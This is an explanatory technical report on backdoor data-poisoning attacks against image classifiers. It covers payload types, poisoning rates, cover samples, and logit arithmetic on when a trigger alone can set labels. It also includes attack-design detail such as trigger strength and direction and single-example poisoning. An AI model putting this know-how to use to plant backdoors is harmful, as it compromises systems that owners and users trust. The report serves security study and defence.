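# Why source-specific and all-to-all backdoors depend on both the trigger and the input's class

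## How classifier backdoors work and the labels they assign

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves on inputs that contain a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance. In an image classifier, the trigger might be a few bright pixels in a corner or a sticker on a road sign, and the misbehaviour is a wrong label. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave one of the first demonstrations. Its road-sign classifier recognised ordinary stop signs but labelled a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign.

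*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a 2020 review by Gao, Doan and colleagues, noted that most research concerned triggers that have the same effect on every image. In other backdoors, the trigger may change the label only for images from one class, or it may move each class to a different wrong label. The label the attacker wants then depends on both the trigger and the image's class. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that backdoors with several target labels succeed less often, but that defences also perform worse against them.

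### Planting a backdoor

An image classifier passes pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds learned constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The output of the last hidden layer is a vector, r, which researchers call the representation of the image. A final layer turns it into one score per class:

z = Wr + b

These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities, and the predicted label is the class with the highest logit. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which examines what backdoors do to representations, splits the classifier at the same point, into a representation and a last layer that takes it as input.

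An example classifier sorts small photographs into ten classes, numbered 0 to 9, where class 0 is aeroplanes and class 3 is cats. The training set holds 5,000 images of each class. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce a loss, which is large when the network gives a low probability to the label attached to an image. The attacker's trigger is a 3-by-3-pixel white square in a corner of the picture. Wang and colleagues use nearly the same set-up, with a white square of that size and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes.

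To plant the backdoor, the attacker picks 2,500 training images from classes 1 to 9, pastes the square onto each and changes its label to 0. Nothing else about the training has to change. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the total loss as a sum over the clean images plus a sum over the poisoned ones, with the same loss function in both. To reduce the loss on a poisoned cat image, the network must raise the logit for class 0 above the logit for class 3, while thousands of clean cat images push the weights in the opposite direction. These updates conflict only while the network responds to both kinds of image in the same way. The square is the only thing that every poisoned image has and the clean images lack, so weights that respond to it can reduce the loss on both. After training, the square also triggers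 class 0 on new photographs. Accuracy on clean ones stays about where it would have been, so an owner who tests the model on clean images sees nothing wrong.

### Four payloads

The payload is the rule that determines which label a triggered image should receive. Wang and colleagues write it as a function G of the image's true class y. The attacker wants the network to assign the label G(y) to an image of class y with the square on it.

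In an all-to-one payload, G(y) = t for every class, where t is a single target label. With t = 0, as in the example above:

| True class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label with the trigger present | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A source-specific payload changes the label only for a chosen set S of source classes. G(y) = t if y is in S, and G(y) = y otherwise. With cats as the only source class:

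| True class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label with the trigger present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Only one entry differs from the correct labels, and there is still only one target label. Yet the bottom row contains nine different labels, because the network must still tell ships from dogs when the square is on them. Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, point out that the number of source classes can range from 1 to K − 1, where K is the number of classes. At K − 1, every class except the target is a source, and the payload is all-to-one. Gao and colleagues call source-specific backdoors "class-specific" and those that act on inputs from any class "class-agnostic".

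An all-to-all payload sends each class to a different label. The usual choice is a shift by one, G(y) = (y + 1) mod K, where "mod K" means that the last class wraps round to label 0:

| True class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label with the trigger present | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 |

Xiang and colleagues observe that one can break an all-to-all attack down into K attacks that share a trigger, each with its own source and target. This accurately describes the poisoned data, but it doesn't explain what a network learns from them, given that the same square has to lead to ten different outputs.

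All-to-X payloads fill the space in between. The attacker sorts the classes into X groups and gives each group its own target label. For X = 3, one possibility is:

| True class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label with the trigger present | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attack is all-to-one when X = 1 and all-to-all when X = K. All four payloads use the same trigger for every image. They exclude attacks that use several triggers, each with its own target label. Wang and colleagues treat these as combinations of all-to-one attacks, and note that some defences built for all-to-one attacks can handle them.

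### Measuring the poison and its effect

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. In the running example it is 2,500 out of 50,000, or 5%. The rate also depends on whether poisoned images are added to the training set or replace clean ones. Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies and kept the originals. Adding 5,000 copies to 50,000 clean images would give a rate of 5,000/55,000, about 9.1%, while overwriting 5,000 of the clean images would give 10%.

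A single overall poisoning rate can also hide large differences in how much of each label's training data is poisoned. Guo and colleagues therefore define a second rate for each class, which is the fraction of training images labelled k that are poisoned. With the all-to-one payload, the 2,500 poisoned images join 5,000 genuine aeroplanes and make up a third of the images labelled 0. If the attacker spreads the same 2,500 evenly over an all-to-all payload, each label has 250 poisoned images among 5,000, or 5%. Comparing the two payloads at the same overall rate therefore means comparing one association with 2,500 examples to ten associations with 250 examples each.

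Source-specific attackers commonly add cover samples, which are training images from non-source classes that carry the trigger and keep their correct labels. Training on a ship image that carries the square but is still labelled as a ship penalises the network for treating the square as sufficient for the target label. Tang and colleagues used cover samples to make the trigger work only in combination with source-class content. Cover samples count towards the poisoning rate because the attacker altered their pixels. The 2.1% of a training set that Tang and colleagues describe as contaminated consists of 2% mislabelled images and 0.1% cover samples.

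The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images, among those the payload covers, that receive the attacker's label. For an all-to-one payload, Guo and colleagues compute it over images from every class except the target. *CASSOCK* (2022), a paper on attacks that get past source-specific defences, computes it over the source classes only. Attack success rates from different papers can therefore cover different sets of test images.

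Source-specific backdoors need a second measure, the false-trigger rate, which is the share of triggered images from non-source classes that wrongly receive the target label. *CASSOCK* calls it the false positive rate. The earlier *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) measured a "class collateral damage rate" separately for each of the eight classes that were neither source nor target. The attack success rate alone can't establish that a backdoor is source-specific. If the attacker wants only cats to change but the network sends every triggered image to label 0, the success rate on cats and the false-trigger rate are both 100%, and the network has learned the all-to-one table. Real results often fall between this case and a fully source-specific backdoor. *T-Backdoor* (2026), which attacks spiking neural networks (networks that compute with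 timed pulses), reports a success rate of 83.67% and a false-trigger rate of 28% for one of its triggers with three source classes.

### Shortcuts

Shortcut learning is the usual explanation for why networks learn triggers so readily. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. A classifier may recognise cows on grass but fail on a cow at the beach, because grass predicted the label well enough in training. In a toy experiment from the paper, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. A trigger is a similar cue that someone has added on purpose, and the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations,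 and Confounders* (2024) lists data poisoning among the deliberate sources of shortcuts.

When several cues predict the label, networks tend to favour the simplest. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary based on it would need. They built images by joining a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label, but the trained networks relied on the digit alone.

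LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a related result for a two-layer network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The true label in their data was the exclusive-or (XOR) of two input bits, so neither bit alone predicted it, while a third bit agreed with the label almost always. The network learned the third bit first, exponentially fast, which hindered its learning of the XOR rule. As the number of input dimensions grew, accuracy approached 100% on examples where the third bit agreed with the label and 0% on examples where it disagreed.

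The preference for simple cues has limits. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing the network's activation function, the non-linear step in each layer, could steer learning towards either half of a similar collage, although long training made the simple cue dominant again. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that more training data can make a complex feature worth learning. None of these experiments closely matches a poisoned training set, because their simple cue is available in every image. In the running example, the white square is missing from 95% of the images, so the network has to learn to recognise the photographs whatever it does with the square. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes the backdoor case more directly: poisoned images resemble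 one another in their trigger, and a network needs only a few neurons to connect that trigger to the target label. This description assumes that the trigger has only one target label.

### The BadNets thought experiment

The all-to-all payload comes from *BadNets*, in which Gu and colleagues added a trigger to MNIST images of handwritten digits. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. In the all-to-all attack, they labeled a triggered digit i as i + 1.

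Gu and colleagues explained what an all-to-all backdoor requires of a network by imagining a system with three parts. Two are copies of an ordinary digit classifier, but the second copy's labels are permuted, so that where the first outputs 3, the second outputs 4. The third part is a separate network that detects the trigger. The system gives the second copy's answer if the trigger is present and the first copy's answer otherwise. An attacker cannot deliver such a system, because in the paper's scenario the customer specifies the network's architecture and pays only for its training. Gu and colleagues therefore asked whether one ordinary network could emulate all three parts, and found that it could, with few errors.

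The trigger detector in this machine only switches between the two copies of the classifier, and the selected copy determines the label from the digit. The same paper also sketches a simpler design, in which a trigger detector runs beside a single classifier and a merging layer produces an output of the attacker's choosing whenever the detector fires. The merging layer can ignore the classifier if that output is always the same label, but with permuted labels it needs the classifier's digit to add one to it. The second copy is only a convenience in the thought experiment, because both copies do identical work until they assign the label, and a real network could share that work.

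The "single target" attack in Gu and colleagues' paper labels triggered images of one digit i as another digit j. They ran it for all 90 ordered pairs of digits, poisoning images of only one digit in each run. The attack is therefore closer to a source-specific attack with one source class, though without the cover samples, and is not all-to-one in the modern sense. The published error rates don't cover the trigger's effect on the other eight digits. In later papers, Guo and colleagues summarise the attack as relabelling poisoned inputs to a target class t, without mentioning the restriction to one source, and Wang and colleagues cite a later version of the work as an example of all-to-one attacks. Comparing the "single target" results with the all-to-all results therefore doesn't show how giving every class the same label differs from giving each class a shifted label.

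The white square covers the same nine pixels in all four tables above, and only the labels differ. When can the trigger alone determine the label?

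## When a trigger alone can produce the label rule, and when it cannot

The trigger alone can determine the label when the attacker wants the same label for every triggered image. An all-to-all payload also requires the image's class, which can't be determined from the white square. A source-specific payload's label table depends on the class too, but a trigger can sometimes produce that table without interacting with the class features. We can distinguish these cases with some arithmetic on logits. The derivations are this report's own, and the cited papers provide definitions and related experiments.

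### A fixed addition to each logit

Take a network that classifies clean images correctly, and write a_k(c) for the logit it gives label k on an image of class c. Correct classification means that a_c(c) is larger than a_k(c) for every other label k. Now let the trigger add an amount b_k to the logit of label k, the same amount on every image:

triggered logit of label k on class c = a_k(c) + b_k

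A trigger has an additive effect when it adds the same amount b_k to class k's logit for every input. (The b_k are separate from the constants b in the last layer's formula, z = Wr + b.) This happens whenever the trigger shifts the representation r by one fixed vector d, because the logits then change from Wr + b to Wr + b + Wd, and Wd is the same for a cat as for a ship. "Additive" here describes the effect on logits, not pixels. Xiang and colleagues distinguish triggers that cover part of an image, like the white square, from faint patterns that slightly change its pixel values. Either kind may or may not have an additive effect on the logits.

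Suppose that on every clean image, the true class has logit 10 and the other nine labels have logit 0. This is close to the state that *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documented in networks that train for a long time. According to a later review, *Neural Collapse* (2022), the representations of each class gather around their mean, the class means spread out symmetrically, and the last layer's weights line up with them. With ten classes, that geometry gives the true class a logit of 9 and every other label −1, up to an overall scale. Adding 1 to all ten logits gives 10 and 0 without changing any prediction. The logits of real test images scatter around these values, and the scatter will matter for source-specific payloads.

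An all-to-one payload with target t needs only one non-zero addition, so a square detector with a strong connection to the target label is enough. If b_t is 11 and the other b_k are 0, a triggered cat scores 10 for cat and 11 for the target, and a triggered ship scores 10 for ship and 11 for the target. In general, b_t has to exceed the largest gap a_c(c) − a_t(c) over the non-target classes. It has no upper limit, because a larger b_t still produces the target label.

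Patterns with roughly this effect exist even for unpoisoned networks. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern, optimised by an attacker against a trained network, that changes the prediction when added to almost any image. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, compared the logits for such a pattern alone with the logits for an image plus the pattern. For a pattern aimed at the label "sea lion", the combined logits correlated strongly with the pattern's own logits and hardly at all with the image's. When a pattern was tailored to a single image, its own logits correlated only weakly with the combined ones, and it formed recognisable features only together with that image.

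### Shifted labels and the cycle of inequalities

Under the all-to-all payload, the next label must overtake the true one for every class c:

a_{c+1}(c) + b_{c+1} > a_c(c) + b_c

With three classes and the logits of 10 and 0, this becomes

b_1 > b_0 + 10

b_2 > b_1 + 10

b_0 > b_2 + 10

The first two lines require b_2 to be more than 20 above b_0, but the third requires it to be more than 10 below b_0, so no numbers satisfy all three.

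The same thing happens with any number of classes K and any clean logits. Add up the K inequalities. Each b_k appears once on the left, where k is the attacker's label, and once on the right, where k is the true label, so all the b terms cancel. What remains is

a_1(0) + a_2(1) + … + a_0(K−1) > a_0(0) + a_1(1) + … + a_{K−1}(K−1)

The terms on the right are the logits of the true labels, and the terms on the left are the logits of the next labels on the same clean images. Because the network classifies clean images correctly, each term on the right is larger than its counterpart on the left, so the inequality is false. An additive trigger effect therefore cannot produce the all-to-all payload, however large the additions are.

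The proof works for any permutation that moves at least one label, not only the shift by one. A permutation uses each label exactly once, so the b terms cancel in the same way, and the remaining inequality again contradicts correct clean classification. This rules out even a payload that only swaps cats and dogs and leaves the other eight classes alone.

An additive effect can achieve only part of an all-to-all attack, even in real networks, which make errors and respond differently to images of the same class. If we pick one image from each of the ten classes, all classified correctly without the trigger, the cycle argument shows that at least one of them must fail to receive the attacker's label. This holds for every such selection, so the attack success rate on correctly classified images, averaged over the classes, cannot exceed 90%. For a payload that swaps the classes in pairs, at least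 one image in each pair must fail, so the limit is 50%.

An attacker could reach 90% only if the next label were already a close second on nearly every clean image. With logits of 10 and 0, the success rate is at most 10%. For a triggered cat (class 3) to receive label 4, b_4 has to be the largest of all the additions. Only one label can have the largest addition, so only one class can receive its intended label.

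With two classes, the all-to-all payload is the exclusive-or rule:

| | True class 0 | True class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0 | 1 |
| Trigger | 1 | 0 |

The label is 1 when the image belongs to class 1 or the trigger is present, but not both. The prediction depends only on D, the logit of label 1 minus the logit of label 0. On clean images, D is negative for class 0 and positive for class 1. The trigger would have to add a positive amount to D to flip class 0 and a negative amount to flip class 1, so a trigger that adds the same amount to every image can't flip both.

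### How a source-specific trigger can avoid the conjunction

Gao and colleagues write that in a class-specific attack the trigger's presence "along with the specific class" determines the outcome. This is correct about inputs and outputs. If cats are the only source class and trucks are the target, an image changes label only if it shows a cat and carries the square. *CASSOCK* goes further and attributes the stealth of source-specific backdoors to training that makes the model learn entangled features of the trigger and the source class. But the input-output rule doesn't imply that anything inside the network has to represent "cat with a square".

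Let the trigger add −10 to the cat logit and +5 to the truck logit, and nothing to the others:

| Image | Clean logits (cat, dog, truck) | Triggered logits (cat, dog, truck) | Triggered label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 5 | truck |
| Dog | 0, 10, 0 | −10, 10, 5 | dog |
| Truck | 0, 0, 10 | −10, 0, 15 | truck |

Images of ships, horses and the other classes behave like images of dogs. The square lowers the cat logit on every image, but this changes the prediction only where "cat" had the highest logit. The effect therefore depends on both the square and the image's class, because the model predicts the class with the highest logit.

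This works only within certain margins. Call the source s and the target t, and let the trigger lower the source logit by β and raise the target logit by τ. The payload then requires:

- on source images, β + τ > a_s(s) − a_t(s), so that the target overtakes the source;
- on source images, τ > a_k(s) − a_t(s) for every other label k, so that the target also beats the runners-up;
- on images of every other non-target class c, τ < a_c(c) − a_t(c), so that the true label survives.

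The attacker can make β as large as desired, because no triggered image is supposed to receive the source label. With logits of 10 and 0, the boost τ can lie anywhere between 0 and 10, but real images can leave no value that works. Suppose one cat looks like a dog, with logits of 10 for cat, 6 for dog and −1 for truck, and one ship has logits of 10 for ship and 6 for truck. The trigger needs a boost above 7 to turn the cat into a truck, but any boost above 4 also turns the ship into a truck. With additions of −10 and +5, the network calls the triggered cat a dog and the triggered ship a truck, which lowers the attack success rate and raises the false-trigger rate.

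*CASSOCK* reports that existing source-specific attacks could hardly achieve a good balance between these two rates. Both the additive account and the entanglement account predict this difficulty, the latter because a network trained on few examples may learn a blurred version of "cat with a square". The trade-off alone is therefore not evidence for one account over the other.

Adversarial perturbations test more cleanly whether one pattern can act on one class without backdoor training. In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) optimised a single pattern to send one source class of an ordinary network to one target class. One term in their loss lowered the source logit, and another raised the target logit above the others. A third kept images from all other classes at their original labels, as cover samples do in a poisoned training set.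 On CIFAR-10, the pattern sent about 80% of source images to the target, compared with about 22% of other images. When they removed the third term, the pattern also sent 98.7% of non-source images to the target.

Raising its weight moved fewer images from the other classes, but also fewer from the source class. On CIFAR-10, a weight of 0.1 moved 98.0% of source images and 68.4% of the others, while a weight of 10 moved 29.4% and 5.1%. The best results came from German traffic signs, where for one pair of signs the pattern moved every source image and at most 1.6% of the others. Benz and colleagues suspect that this dataset is easy because images of the same sign vary so little. The margins above suggest the same, since less scatter leaves a wider range for τ. Benz and colleagues did not measure whether the pattern changed the logits by the same amount on every image, so the experiment shows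 that a selective pattern is possible but not that its effect is additive.

Even without a chosen target, a single pattern can suppress correct predictions mainly on selected classes. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) looked for patterns that make a network misclassify inputs from some classes but not others. One of their patterns cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 81 percentage points on the first five classes and by 10 points on the remaining five.

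Several source classes can share a target in the same way, with the trigger lowering all their logits and raising the target's. When all nine non-target classes are sources, this becomes the all-to-one solution, because adding −10 to those nine labels and +5 to trucks gives the same predictions as adding +15 to trucks alone. On ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, Benz and colleagues' patterns for three sources and one target moved around 70% of source images and 28% of the others on two of the networks they tested.

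### Two sources with two targets

Sending cats to trucks and ships to dogs with one square is much harder. The truck logit must end up above the dog logit on a triggered cat, but below it on a triggered ship. If clean logits are 10 for the true class and 0 for the others, the truck and dog logits both start at 0 on cats and ships, so the first requirement is b_truck > b_dog and the second is b_dog > b_truck. Suppressing the cat and ship logits doesn't help, because the conflict is between the two target logits.

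Without the assumption of equal logits, adding the two demands together gives a test. Sources s_1 and s_2 can go to targets t_1 and t_2 only if

a_{t_1}(s_1) + a_{t_2}(s_2) > a_{t_2}(s_1) + a_{t_1}(s_2)

The payload has to pair sources with targets in the way that the clean network's logits already favor. Suppose cats have a clean logit of 4 for "dog" and trucks have a clean logit of 4 for "automobile", while the other wrong labels are at 0. A trigger that adds −10 to both "cat" and "truck" makes the second-highest logit the highest in each case, so cats are classified as dogs and trucks as automobiles. No additive effect can send these cats to "automobile" and these trucks to "dog".

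The test extends to any payload. An additive effect can change how many classes receive each label, but among all the ways of assigning the same labels to the classes, it can only produce one with the highest total of clean logits. For a permutation, that is the assignment in which every class keeps its own label.

This also explains why an all-to-all attack doesn't reduce to K easy problems, even though Xiang and colleagues decompose it into K attacks with a common trigger. Each of the ten source-target attacks has an additive solution on its own, which adds −10 to the source's logit and +5 to the target's. When all ten are combined, every label is a source once and a target once, so every logit changes by −5 and no prediction changes.

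The experiments with adversarial patterns are loosely consistent with this account. Benz and colleagues reported only "limited success" in preliminary trials with several sources and several targets, and they gave no figures.

Wang and colleagues describe an all-to-X backdoor as recognising which group of classes an image belongs to and predicting the target assigned to that group. A fixed addition cannot recognise the group. They also argue that an attacker should pair each group with a target far from it in the representation, so that triggered cats and dogs become trucks rather than birds. This advice conflicts with the additive model, because nearby targets would be easier if the trigger worked by suppressing the true class and exposing a runner-up. Their attack succeeds more often with distant targets and groups of similar classes, which is some evidence that networks trained on several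 targets use something other than a fixed addition. The evidence is indirect, because a distant target may help training for reasons that the logit model leaves out.

### What the square reveals about the label

The payloads also differ in how much a network can learn about the label from the square alone in the training data. Mutual information measures this as the average reduction, in bits, in uncertainty about the label from knowing whether the square is present. The uncertainty for ten equally likely labels is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

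In the running example with an all-to-one payload, suppose the poisoned images come evenly from classes 1 to 9. Label 0 then covers 15% of the training set and each other label about 9.4%, so the uncertainty about the label is 3.304 bits. The label is certain when the square is present, but 3.322 bits of uncertainty remain when it is absent, which happens 95% of the time. The average uncertainty after checking for the square is therefore 0.95 × 3.322, or 3.156 bits, a reduction of about 0.15 bits. The reduction is small only because the square is rare.

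With an all-to-all payload and 250 poisoned images from each class, all ten labels are equally common both among images with the square and among images without it, so the square alone gives zero bits of information about the label. The square becomes informative once the class is known. An image of a cat has label 3 with probability 95% and label 4 with probability 5%, which is 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and knowing whether the square is present removes all of it.

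| Payload and altered images | Bits from the square alone | Bits from the square once the class is known |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one: 2,500 from the nine non-target classes | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Cats only: 2,500 cats, no cover samples | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Cats only: 250 cats and 2,250 cover samples, 250 from each other class | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| All-to-all: 250 from each class | 0 | 0.29 |

The first and last rows are nearly equal in the right-hand column, so a network that already recognises the classes can gain about as much from the square under either payload. Under the all-to-one payload, though, a network can get a good part of that gain before it recognises anything else. Cover samples matter so much because without them, as the second row shows, every image with the square has the target label, and the square alone is as informative as in an all-to-one attack.

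Gradients lead to the same contrast. With cross-entropy loss, the average push on b_k from the triggered images is the share of them with label k minus the average probability that the network gives k on them. Under the all-to-one payload, all triggered images have the target label, but a network that has learned the clean classes and not the trigger gives that label a probability near 0 on them. The push on the target label's b_k is therefore close to 1, its maximum. Under the all-to-all payload, each label has a 10% share, and a network that treats the classes symmetrically gives each label an average probability of 10%, so the push is zero. The loss is convex in the b_k, so a zero push means that no other additions would do better, and in this idealised case the best additive response to an all-to-all trigger is to ignore it.

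### What a nonlinear network can still learn

This rules out a fixed addition to the logits, but a network could still learn the all-to-all payload because hidden layers can make the trigger's effect depend on the input's class. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues use the term "conditional linearity" for this kind of dependence in label-specific attacks.

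A small construction shows what is required. Let h_c be a class feature that equals 1 on images of class c and 0 otherwise, and let T equal 1 when the square is present and 0 when it is not. Add one hidden unit per class with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

u_c = max(0, h_c + T − 1)

This unit equals 1 only when the image belongs to class c and contains the square. We can set the logit of label k to 10h_k − 10u_k + 10u_{k−1}, treating the last label as the one before label 0. On a clean cat, the cat logit is 10 and the rest are 0. On a triggered cat, u_3 is 1, which lowers the cat logit to 0 and raises the logit of label 4 to 10. The all-to-all payload takes ten of these conjunction units, a source-specific payload with one source can use just one, and an all-to-one payload needs none.

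Gu and colleagues showed that training can find something equivalent. Their handwritten-digit network had two convolutional layers, a hidden layer of 512 ReLU units and an output layer. After all-to-all poisoning, its average error was 0.48% on clean digits and 0.56% on triggered ones, counting the attacker's labels as correct for the latter. Allowing for the clean errors, an additive effect could have reached a success rate of at most about 90.5%. The network reached 99.4%, so the trigger's effect on the logits must have depended on the digit. A success rate below 90% would not prove that the effect was additive, because the network might have learned a conjunction badly.

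Even an unpoisoned network can respond to one fixed pattern differently on different images. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, optimised a single perturbation to send each image in a batch to its own target label, and it worked on every image in batches of up to about 160. The swap test makes a fixed addition a very unlikely explanation. If the targets are random, a pair of images has about an even chance of passing the test, so the chance that all 80 separate pairs in a batch of 160 pass is around one in 10²⁴. However, Fort's patterns fit particular images, and an all-to-all trigger has to work on new images of each class. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Router*, came closer to that with patterns that steer unseen images towards targets according to their content. On one multimodal language model, their success rates were 93% with two targets and 66% with five.

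Theory also shows that standard training can learn exclusive-or. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) considered inputs of d random bits, with the label given by the exclusive-or of two of them. A two-layer ReLU network learned the rule from a number of examples only slightly more than proportional to d. During training, individual units first found the relevant pair of bits, then grew and came into balance. By contrast, a network whose weights stay near their starting values needs on the order of d² examples and d² steps, according to *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024).

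Glasgow's data differ from a poisoned training set in two ways. First, the relevant bits are part of the input, whereas an image classifier has to learn to recognise cats before it can combine "cat" with anything. Second, the bits are balanced, so neither is useful without the other. In the running example, by contrast, a network that ignores the square still fits 95% of its training images.

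## How few poisoned examples a standalone trigger needs in theory

For an all-to-one payload, one poisoned training example can be enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved this for linear classifiers and for one family of neural networks in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. Their attacker sees none of the training data and knows only how many examples there are, how the model learns from them, and some general limits, such as the greatest length R of any clean input (an image here is a vector of pixel values). However, the trigger may have to be very strong.

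### One example along one direction

The linear classifier gives an input x the score f·x, where f is a vector of learned weights, and predicts +1 if the score is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. Training minimises

½‖f‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y f·x)

The first term keeps the weights small. The second penalises every example that does not score at least 1 on the correct side, and C sets the balance between the two. The attacker picks a random direction u and adds a single example ru, of length r, with the label +1. This example contains only the trigger, with no cat or ship. At test time the attacker adds a multiple of u to an ordinary input.

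Suppose that training ended with the poisoned example scoring less than 1. Its penalty would still be active, so it would contribute Cru to the weights and Cr² to its own score. The clean examples can oppose this only to the extent that they overlap with u. If the cosine between u and each of the n clean examples is at most τ in size, they can lower the score by at most CnτRr. Once r is large enough that

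r² − nτRr > 1/C

the poisoned example would score more than 1 after all, which is a contradiction. It must therefore score at least 1. If clean scores lie between −B and B, adding B copies of the poisoned vector to any input brings its score to 0 or above, and the classifier predicts +1 whatever the true class. The theorem covers an all-to-one payload with two labels.

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most data, which keeps τ small, but the condition multiplies τ by n. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, all the cosines stay below about 0.088 with 95% probability, so the poisoned example would have to be about 4,400 times as long as the longest clean image. This is a worst case, and far shorter examples work on real data. When Peinemann and colleagues trained models to distinguish CIFAR-10 vehicles from animals, a poisoned example no longer than the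 longest clean image was enough, with a test-time patch about four times that length.

Clean examples don't counteract a trigger that lies along a direction they don't use. Suppose one pixel is black, with value 0, in every clean image, and let u point along it. Then τ is 0 and the condition becomes r > 1/√C. With C = 1, the value in the experiments, any length above 1 works, however large the training set. The backdoor also doesn't reduce clean accuracy, because the weight on that pixel is multiplied by zero in every clean image. Peinemann and colleagues checked this by adding an input dimension that was always zero in the clean data. On 100 test samples, the clean and poisoned linear models gave the same predictions to two decimal places. The corner of a handwritten-digit image, where Gu and colleagues put their bright pixels, is nearly unused, but the corner of a CIFAR-10 photograph isn't,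 because it can contain sky, grass or road.

The proof for ReLU networks needs more assumptions. The layers must be very wide, the network must have no bias terms (the added constants), and training must move the weights only a limited distance from their random starting values. Under these conditions, the angles between the poisoned example and the clean data change in a predictable way from layer to layer, so a long enough poisoned example still controls its own output. Triggering the backdoor relies on a property of networks without biases, which is that multiplying the input by α multiplies the output by α:

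f(x + αx_p) = α f(x_p + x/α)

Here x_p is the poisoned example. When α is large, the image x is a small disturbance to it, and the network gives the sum the poisoned label. In the experiments, networks with three to five hidden layers gave every patched test input that label.

The same equation shows why this proof can't extend to an all-to-all payload. As α grows, the output depends increasingly on x_p alone, so a trigger strong enough for the theorem would outweigh the class features that the shifted labels depend on.

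### Trading numbers for strength

The earlier *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) examines more broadly what makes an attack succeed. Its attacker selects each training example with probability ρ, adds a fixed vector and relabels the example as class 0 whatever its true class, so the payload is again all-to-one. An attack counts as successful if the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs stays within a constant factor of a clean model's error as the training set grows.

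A backdoor attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data, the trigger's direction and length, and the distribution of the clean data. If the poisoned share is fixed and the clean data are Gaussian, the best trigger direction is the one in which the data vary least, and the trigger's squared length must grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any length works in that direction. But the upper bound on the error on triggered inputs contains a factor of 1/ρ, where ρ is the poisoned share, and this factor equals n when only one of n examples is poisoned. Wang, Xian and colleagues left open whether an attack could succeed with a vanishing poisoned share, and Peinemann and colleagues answered that question.

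One of the 2024 experiments closely resembles the white-square example. It used a 3-by-3 square in the corner of CIFAR-10 images and a poisoning rate of 5%. The model assigned the attacker's label to 51% of triggered images when the square's pixels had a value of 1 out of 255, 80% when the value was 10, and 99% when it was 30.

The same square appeared in training and testing there. An attacker may have less freedom at test time, when the trigger has to be a small sticker on a real sign, for example. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, therefore kept the test trigger fixed and varied only the training trigger. In their model, two classes form Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, and the number of input dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples. The attacker takes a share φ of the training set, all from the −1 class, adds αv to each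 example and changes its label to +1. A regularised linear classifier then learns a weight vector θ. A test trigger of strength α_test shifts the score of every input by α_test(v·θ), so the attack depends on the weight that training gives to the direction v. For the squared loss, that weight is approximately

v·θ = Aα / (B + Dα²)

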